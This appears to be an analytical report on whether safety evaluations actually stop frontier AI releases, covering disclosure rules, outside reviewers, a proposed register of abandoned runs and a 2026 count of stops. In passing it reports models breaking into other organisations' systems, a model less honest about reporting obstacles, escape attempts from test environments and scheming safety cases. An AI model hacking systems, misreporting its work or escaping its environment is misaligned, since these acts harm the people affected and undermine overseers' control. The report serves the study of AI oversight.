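OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires tests of some agents that only employees use, but OpenAI's commitment to publish results is for major deployments. OpenAI announced within a day that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level. The framework required safeguards at that point but does not seem to have required the announcement.

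Anthropic's policy requires more, since its risk reports must cover the riskiest internal models, including any that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. But this applies only to models in internal use on the report's "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. If employees used a model for two months and Anthropic withdrew it a week before that date, the report apparently would not have to cover it. The required review of decisions to begin internal use might still bring the model into the report, but the wording is unclear.

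Securities law works differently because its purpose is to inform investors. Anthropic filed the documents for its share offering on 26 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) reports that, on page 52, the company disclosed a recent decision to delay the initial training of a new base model by more than a month, to better protect the model and the company's intellectual property from theft. This is probably the delay that Amodei described on 30 November. If so, investors could read about it five weeks before he explained it.

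The documents for a share offering can reveal a company's decision to stop work on a model that doesn't exist yet. But the company has to disclose only what investors would consider important, and lawyers write the disclosures to protect it from lawsuits. A cheap training run that ended after an alarming test result might matter very little to shareholders, even if it mattered a great deal for safety. Companies that don't sell shares to the public mostly don't have these duties.

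### The dispute over the Mythos deadline

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the day employees could begin to use Claude Mythos Preview. It required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the analysis in the latest risk report. This duty applied when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, and also within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

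A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that this was probably too late. Its stronger argument concerns the first duty, which covers public deployment. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic quoted that duty to explain why it was publishing the discussion. Only selected organisations had access to the model, so Anthropic apparently considered restricted outside access to be public deployment. By that standard, the duty should have applied earlier, because Anthropic wrote in its announcement that many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

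One reader replied that a deployment is naturally called "public" only if members of the general public can use the model, which they still could not do on 7 April. The passage in the system card might have come from an earlier card, or from a draft written when Anthropic still planned a general release. On this reading, Anthropic published before it had to. Another reader objected that Anthropic should not benefit from the ambiguity of its own promises. Anthropic did not reply in the discussion.

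The defence is reasonable as a reading of the words "publicly deploy", but it leaves a strange gap. The policy would have had rules for models that only employees use and for models that everyone can use, but none for a model given to large technology companies, as Mythos Preview was when Anthropic first released it.

The argument about the 30-day deadline is weaker, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that the model is risky enough. If it made that determination on 24 February, the deadline was 25 March and it published 13 days late. If it made it on 9 March or later, or never made it, it met the deadline. Anthropic did not say plainly whether the model had met the condition. It judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers can reasonably disagree about whether that is a *significant* increase. The post itself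 describes this part of the case as uncertain.

A 13-day delay would probably have done little harm. The bigger problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether there was a delay, because the deadline depends on when Anthropic made a judgement, and only Anthropic knows that date. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic reported completing one round of evaluations three days late under an earlier version of the policy, which set a three-month interval. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing.

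Anthropic has since revised the wording on internal models, but version 3.4 still counts the 30 days from the determination and does not say when Anthropic must make it. Suppose employees start using a model, a test goes badly, and Anthropic withdraws the model two weeks later without having made a formal determination. Anthropic would then have no internally deployed model to report on, so it arguably would not have to disclose anything to the public.

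### What redaction and outside review do to the evidence

A company can publish a report on an unreleased model and still remove the details that outsiders need. Anthropic's policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among the reasons for redaction. Since July 2026, it has required Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February lists one appendix in its table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". This is better than silent omission, but readers can't tell whether the missing material would change their view of the risk.

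An outside reviewer can partly solve this problem by reading the full version and publishing an opinion. Anthropic tried this with a *2025 pilot risk report*, showing METR the redacted text and asking whether the redactions were appropriate. The current policy requires outside review only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

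METR, one such reader, reviewed the February report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of research speeding up greatly before AI could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

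But METR agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. Its own evaluations indicated that the model was not capable enough, and nobody had publicly reported it automating an important field since its release. The lack of such reports would not be evidence of low risk if nobody outside the company had used the model. An outside review of a withheld model therefore depends much more on what the company provides.

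METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the August report, which included Model 2. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

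Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also admitted, "We redacted a lot". He thought publishing the causes of Anthropic's faster progress would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to speed up too. METR could still publish its estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In principle, a reviewer could likewise publish the number of abandoned runs without describing them.

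Outside review also takes time. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the report's coverage date. Anthropic had released several newer models by then, so the review was more useful as a check on past judgements than as a warning.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees, and Altman promised to match this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing a finished model is not enough. It points out that severe risks can arise during internal use, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warning signs, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. The same argument applies to decisions to stop a model, since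 an evaluator who arrives just before launch will never see the models stopped earlier.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, though METR may question these publicly.

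Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has a narrow assignment and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture and will pay it directly. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

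OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman promised. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using the run's checkpoints and monitoring records.

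Apollo will also have access to "training intervention records", which could show when OpenAI changed or halted a run. But it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter a lot for decisions to stop a run, because the people who made them may not have written down their reasons. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

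These evaluators are better placed than any previous outsiders to learn about undisclosed abandoned runs and cancelled releases, but the assignments that the companies have described do not include listing them. An evaluator who studies one large run chosen in advance will learn little about the full set of runs, including those that were abandoned or never led to a release.

### What a register recovered in medicine

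Medical researchers have measured how much a complete list of trials can change a conclusion. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must normally submit its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the main outcome it will measure. The FDA therefore knows about trials before anyone knows their results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the articles in medical journals.

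| FDA's judgement of the result | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The drugs also appeared about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, although each still did better than a placebo.

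Suppose that researchers had known only that 74 trials took place. They could have calculated limits by assuming first that all 23 unpublished trials were negative, and then that all were positive:

48 / 74 = 65%  and  (48 + 23) / 74 = 96%

The true share of 51% lies outside this range. The limits would have been correct if the published reports had been accurate, but journals reported 11 trials as successes that the FDA did not consider successful. A count of unreleased AI models would have the same weakness unless someone also held the original plans and the results.

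The study also left out the trials of any antidepressant that a company abandoned after poor results, because it covered only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. An AI register that companies completed only when they launched a model would similarly omit unreleased models, which are the cases that matter most here.

### The smallest useful register

Amodei's November proposals contain part of the solution. Mathur reports that he wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a frontier model or using it internally. If a regulator received these assessments, it would have a record of each run whatever happened later. A useful register could be simpler:

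| What the developer records | When | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Planned computing power, within a broad range, and any earlier model it builds on | Before training | The number of projects and how they are related |
| Intended use: general release, selected customers, internal work or research | Before training, with later changes dated | Whether a stopped model was ever meant for customers |
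| Planned safety tests and the results that would change the plan | Before testing | Missing tests and altered standards |
| Outcome: released, restricted, internal only, paused or ended | Within 30 days of the decision | The number of hidden stops |
| Reasons, with the test results under seal | With the outcome | Whether a better result would probably have changed the decision |

A regulator or independent auditor would hold the entries. It could publish yearly counts of outcomes and reasons, and release the entries after a delay of perhaps 18 months. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the register would have contained the model's scores and the standard it missed. The auditor could then have checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard seven weeks later. For Model 2, the register would have shown whether Anthropic considered the model exploratory before testing it or only afterwards.

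Companies would object that even a short entry could reveal trade secrets. A rival that learned of a huge run would know when to expect a new model, which justifies reporting in broad ranges and after a delay. Amodei put even the gap between US and Chinese models at only six to 12 months, so most plans would be out of date after 18 months. A rival that learned why a run failed could also avoid the same mistake. That concern could last longer, but the public entry could give the reason as "alignment evaluation" without describing the training method. US rules on drug trials make a similar compromise by letting companies postpone publishing results for products that regulators have not yet approved.

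Yearly counts would be difficult to keep secret on these grounds, because they reveal little about how to build a model.

A register can't include every model a company trains, since most are experiments. A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, as in SB 53, would keep the list short. Under Denain and Wu's cost assumptions, a run of that size costs between $120 million and $560 million, so OpenAI's 2024 research budget could have paid for about 40 at most.

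But such a threshold works poorly for reinforcement learning. SB 53 adds later training to the computing used for the base model, so each small variation on a large base model would qualify. If the register instead counted each run separately, it might miss many of the runs that companies paused in 2026. One solution would be a single entry for each base model, with a further entry when a version gets a planned release date, goes into wide internal use, or has further training that uses more than a tenth as much computing as the base model did. A company could stay below that limit by splitting a run into parts, so the parts would have to count together.

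The most serious problem with a register is that it could discourage companies from testing for danger. If an alarming result creates a permanent record, a manager may prefer not to run the test. Existing rules have this weakness too, since SB 53's summaries depend on an assessment and Anthropic's 30-day period depends on a determination. The start of a training run is a better trigger for an entry, because a company can't produce a model without one. Penalties should also apply to missing entries, not to bad results.

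Drug trials suggest that a legal duty to report results is not enough without enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined more than 4,000 trials that US law required to report results. Only 41% reported on time, and 64% had reported by the end of the study, although the law allowed fines.

AI companies could also appear to comply while keeping failures off the record. A team might run informal checks, fix or abandon whatever fails, and schedule the official test only for models that it expects to pass. Or it might start training first and register the run only if the early results looked good. Late registration is easier to catch, because large runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and an embedded evaluator could compare the computing logs with the dates in the register. To catch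 informal screening, the evaluator would also need to see the informal tests or run its own tests on earlier checkpoints.

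## What the incomplete record can show about evaluation influence

No register of unreleased models and abandoned training runs exists, so anyone judging the influence of evaluations has to rely on the launches and stops that are public. Among people who follow the industry closely, some think evaluations rarely stop anything, some think they have more influence than outsiders can see, and some think companies exaggerate their own restraint. Each view could be right about some companies or stages of development.

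### The view that evaluations rarely stop anything

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the major developers already test their models before release and would be insane not to, but "that does not mean those tests have any teeth". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also plays down the pauses, listing the releases and training runs that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed but adding that "neither is stopping".

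In his review of Anthropic's August risk report, Mowshowitz more specifically expects that if a model crosses a risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. But he also expects developers to act on an obvious danger even when no threshold has technically been crossed, and he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had so far made seemingly good release decisions. His complaint is therefore that test results do not bind the companies, though they may still often pay attention to them. Mythos Preview fits this description well, since Anthropic held it back although its policy did not require that.

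If evaluations rarely stop anything, we would expect developers to usually launch on schedule after a bad result, perhaps with an extra filter, and to tend to loosen thresholds that a model is about to reach. A single cancelled launch would not refute this view, because "rarely" allows for exceptions. Several would be a problem for it, as would a developer keeping to an inconvenient threshold when it had a plausible excuse to change it. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against the view, but its release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles, is some evidence for it.

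The documents published with launches are a poor test of this view, even for experts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of their own. Google's framework allows an external launch only after the company finds its assessment of dangerous capabilities acceptable, and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the safety case. The reviewers still could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on the launch or had meant it as research. This was harder to settle because Google published the framework's section on this kind of risk after the safety case and the model card, and called the approach exploratory.

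### The view that much of the influence is hidden

People inside the companies tend to describe more restraint than outsiders can see. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to act in line with its mission. Axios reported that Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference in August that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

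Amodei's essay contains two examples besides the delayed pretraining run, both disclosed after the fact. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

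Johnson describes the six-week delay as a delay to the model's release. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Associated Press account, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* both describe it as a delay to pretraining. The essay therefore describes three decisions, and a reader relying on Johnson's article could easily count fewer.

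*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports insiders' claims that both companies have struggled to make their strongest unreleased models safe enough to release. If the insiders are right, some safety-related delays are probably hidden now. But some insiders also feared that executives would put profits first, which supports the more sceptical view of evaluations' influence.

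Some influence would not appear even in a complete list of stops. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, Scripps News reports. The wait will affect the schedule of later projects, but probably nobody will record it as a stop. Anthropic has also built a system that ends a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment, according to Fortune. The system could end many tasks without the company announcing a pause.

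If this view is right, past stops should continue to become public, and safety should be a common reason for them. Embedded evaluators who read internal records should find safety stops that the companies never announced. If they find few, or if most hidden stops resemble Google's abandonment of Gemini 3.5 Pro, that would be evidence against the view. Amodei's examples and the February rollback that Anthropic disclosed in August both fit the view, but they are weak evidence because Anthropic chose what to disclose and has little reason to publish bad results that changed nothing. Assessing Amodei's claim, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are hard to see.

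### The view that companies exaggerate their restraint

Discussing Mythos Preview, the software developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz around a new model", as quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. But he added that "in this case I expect their caution is warranted".

Others suspected that Anthropic lacked the chips to serve Mythos Preview widely. Fortune (2026) reported this suspicion in April, and Adepu, in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, writes that OpenAI told investors the delay was due to limited computing power. OpenAI presumably knew much about what it costs to run a large model, but it was competing with Anthropic for investors' money, so its opinion deserves somewhat less weight.

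If this view is right, withheld models should turn out to be ordinary once outsiders use them, or companies should release them with few new safeguards when chips become available. Companies should also announce restraint at commercially convenient times. Anthropic's schedule in June offers some support. According to The Next Web, the company filed confidentially for its share offering on 1 June, called for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June, and released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. But a company that publishes so much will often make safety and commercial announcements close together, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

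The evidence about the model itself fits the publicity explanation less well. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Maintainers of Linux and of the widely used tool curl independently described a sudden rise in useful bug reports written with AI, though they were not describing Mythos Preview in particular.

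A shortage of chips is harder to rule out. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, but this is weak evidence against a shortage because it was only about 0.3% of the company's annualised revenue, which Fortune put at $30 billion that month. The general release of Fable 5 two months later is better evidence, because a severe shortage should have prevented that release too, unless Fable 5 needed much less computing power or new chips had arrived. Fable 5 also had safeguards that blocked high-risk requests, as one would expect if misuse was a real concern.

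### "Never" and "often"

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that evaluations have never stopped a release. Showing that evaluations often stop releases requires comparing the number of such cases with the number of projects.

Whether a case refutes the claim that evaluations have never stopped a model depends on what counts as an evaluation and what counts as stopping. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the US think tank CSIS separates tests for misalignment from dangerous capability evaluations, as developers do. The answer is different for each type.

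| Version of the claim | Closest case in 2026 | Does the case refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| No safety evaluation has ever stopped a planned release | GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, if OpenAI's account is broadly true |
| No dangerous capability evaluation has ever kept a finished model from the general public | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably, though cost may have contributed |
| No dangerous capability evaluation has ever triggered a published threshold and slowed a model's development | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
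| No test of safeguards has ever postponed a launch | Anthropic's pause on general releases | Yes, according to Amodei |
| No dangerous capability evaluation has ever led a developer to cancel a planned release outright | None known | No |

What is known about the GPT-6.1 Astra case depends on what OpenAI told reporters. Free Press Journal calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and notes that the original report did not name the two evaluations on which the model did worse. A purely commercial explanation for shelving it is unlikely, because OpenAI released a similar model seven weeks later and so evidently wanted to sell one.

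"Often" is harder to define than "never". It could mean one project in ten or one in two, and a share of 15% would meet only the first threshold. Anyone making the claim should therefore state what share they mean by "often", as well as the denominator.

### A count for 2026

The count covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from 1 January to 30 November 2026 and uses definitions that someone else could apply. A project is a general-purpose model that was in the developer's top model line at the time and that the developer offered, or planned to offer, to customers. Versions launched together from the same base model count as one project. A stop is a decision not to offer the model to the general public, so a delay does not count.

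Under this rule, there were ten known launches:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, counting Argon from its announcement

The three known stops were Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 3.5 Pro. Evaluations appear to have caused the first two. The count excludes Anthropic's Model 2, because the company said it had no plan to release the model, and Anthropic's delayed launches, because they may still happen. It also excludes pauses in training. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that OpenAI considers GPT-6.1 Astra a separate case from its September pause, so a count that included both would need to list them separately.

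The formula from the earlier discussion of selection bias then gives the following shares, with lower and upper limits where there are hidden stops.

| Counting choice | No hidden stops | Five hidden stops | Twenty hidden stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main count: two of 13 projects | 15% | 11% to 39% | 6% to 67% |
| Only one of the two stops attributed to evaluations | 8% | 6% to 33% | 3% to 64% |
| Fifteen more launches from cheaper product lines | 7% | 6% to 21% | 4% to 46% |
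| Stops plus two launches changed by evaluations | 31% | 22% to 50% | 12% to 73% |

The second row is for readers who reject one of the two attributions. They might think cost explains Mythos Preview, or count only dangerous capability evaluations, which excludes GPT-6.1 Astra. The third row uses a wider rule that includes models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash. Fifteen is approximate. The last row adds Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released with safeguards that followed worrying results about hacking.

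The results depend heavily on the number of hidden stops because only 13 projects are known. With 20 hidden stops, outsiders would be unaware of 20 of 33 decisions (61%), so the range would be 61 percentage points wide. The answer would then depend mostly on an assumption about models unknown outside the companies.

It can be more useful to ask what a particular conclusion assumes about hidden stops. For evaluations to have stopped more than half of these projects, there would have to be at least ten hidden stops, all caused by evaluations. The conclusion that they stopped fewer than 1% requires more than 187 hidden stops, none caused by evaluations, or more than 87 if only one of the two known stops is attributed to evaluations. So for 2026, the claim that evaluations stop almost no projects at the top of these companies' ranges is hard to defend unless one rejects both attributions. The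 claim that they stop more than half also needs a strong assumption, but not an impossible one.

Twenty hidden stops would mean nearly seven abandoned flagship products per company in 11 months. That seems too many for products with launch dates, and OpenAI's version numbers have no obvious gap from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 or from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. But a company can easily drop a model before giving it a number. Twenty is more plausible if a project includes any model the company vaguely intended to sell.

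These figures should not be applied to other years. Most of the known safety cases date from 2026, so the same rule would probably give a lower share for 2025. Choosing 2026 for its many stops and then treating its share as typical would repeat the error of studying only the fastest-growing economies.

### Why so many stops became public in 2026

The number of stops that outsiders know about is the product of four quantities:

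known stops = projects × share with bad results × share of those stopped × share of stops disclosed

Suppose developers worked on 20 projects in a year, 10% had bad results, developers stopped a quarter of those, and a fifth of the stops became public. Outsiders would expect to hear of 0.1 stops a year, or one every ten years. If each of the four quantities doubled, the expected number would rise to 1.6 a year, 16 times as many. Moderate changes in these quantities could therefore produce a cluster of publicly known stops, and outsiders could not tell from the total alone which quantities had changed.

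There is good evidence that models became more dangerous, which would raise the share with bad results. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' systems. Four developers would be unlikely to have such incidents within a few months if the models' abilities had not grown. However, the way the companies tested the models may explain some of the difference. Axios reports that Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for its tests, and that one outside test environment was misconfigured and allowed internet access.

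The same incidents also show how disclosure can make incidents appear clustered. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but according to KTVU, Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's incidents came to light only after OpenAI's disclosure. Companies were also publishing more by choice. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's August risk report revealed a lot that the company did not have to disclose. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the exact dates of its September pause in a general account of its safety measures on 18 November. In earlier years, similar pauses might never have become public.

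It is less certain that developers became more willing to stop after a bad result. They had political reasons to be careful. When OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, the Trump administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay. Such pressure could lead a company both to stop more projects and to disclose more of the ones it stops, so greater disclosure is not evidence against greater caution.

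An audit of older records would help separate the explanations. If embedded evaluators found that the same companies had stopped as large a share of their projects for safety reasons in 2024 and 2025, the main change would be in disclosure. If they found almost no such cases, they could run the 2026 tests on models released in those years. Easy passes would suggest that the newer models were more dangerous, while results as bad as those of the models companies later stopped would suggest that companies had adopted better tests or higher standards.

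One small example of such a comparison already exists. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol before creating its test with tempting targets, and the model did badly on that test. A developer today might hesitate to launch a model with that score. So some bad results in 2026 probably came from testing for the first time for behaviour that earlier models already had.

### Four signs that an evaluation mattered

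Without internal records, outsiders can look for signs that a decision depended on a test result. Four of these signs are fairly easy to check: a threshold fixed beforehand, a launch already scheduled, a real cost to the company, and a change after the result.

A sign is informative only if it is more common when an evaluation caused the decision than when something else did. If 80% of stops caused by safety evaluations show a sign and only 20% of other stops do, finding it quadruples the odds that an evaluation was responsible. The table includes Gemini 3.5 Pro, a cancelled model with no known safety motive, to allow this comparison.

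| Case | Threshold fixed beforehand | Launch already scheduled | Real cost | Change after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | No public date | Probably, in lost sales | Restricted access; safeguards in later models |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | No public date | Yes, in delays and computing | Stricter controls and better refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None published | Yes, October | Yes, a lost launch | Unclear; its successor had a similar failing |
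| Anthropic's pause on general releases | A standard, not published | Yes, according to Amodei | Yes, according to Amodei | Not yet known |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | No | Yes, June | Yes, months without a new Pro model | New training data to improve coding |

Gemini 3.5 Pro has every sign except the threshold. The other three signs can therefore show that a decision was serious and that some test result probably contributed to it, but they provide little evidence of whether it was a *safety* test. Only a threshold written for a safety evaluation links the decision to a safety result in advance.

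A threshold is less informative if the developer can change it after seeing the results. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August risk report narrowed the definition for new biological weapons to whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. He thinks this focus is reasonable but worries about neglecting other routes to such weapons. Outsiders should therefore check which wording was in force when the tests began. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of evaluation influence, because OpenAI acted on a threshold it had already published.

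A scheduled launch also helps, because it shows what the company would have done otherwise. GPT-6.1 Astra was expected in a particular month, but GPT-6 Astra had no announced date against which outsiders could measure its delay. Schedules also slip for ordinary reasons, so a missed date is much more informative when the company explains the delay promptly and in detail.

The best evidence against a publicity motive would be that the delays left Anthropic worse off overall. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delays that he called costly, according to WPXI. The delays may have reassured investors, or at least not worried them much. But the rise doesn't prove that the delays did Anthropic no harm. The company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reports, and shares that volatile can rise sharply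 for many reasons. Amodei's essay also covered much more than the delays. A better measure would be the customers or the technical lead that Anthropic lost to competitors, though those losses may take months to become visible.

A change after the result is good evidence of influence if it addresses the specific problem the test found. General improvements are less convincing, because companies strengthen their safeguards with most new models anyway. OpenAI's stricter controls on GPT-6 Astra addressed the risk its tests had identified. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the corresponding change would have been more honest reporting in the next release, but the published results for GPT-6.2 Astra do not clearly show this improvement.

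None of these cases has all four signs, but Anthropic's pause on general releases could come close. The company would have to name the launches it postponed, publish the standard its classifiers missed and show that it had set the standard before the tests. It would also have to give the classifiers' scores before and after the improvements. If it resumes releases without disclosing this, outsiders will know that it paused but will still have to trust Amodei about the reason.
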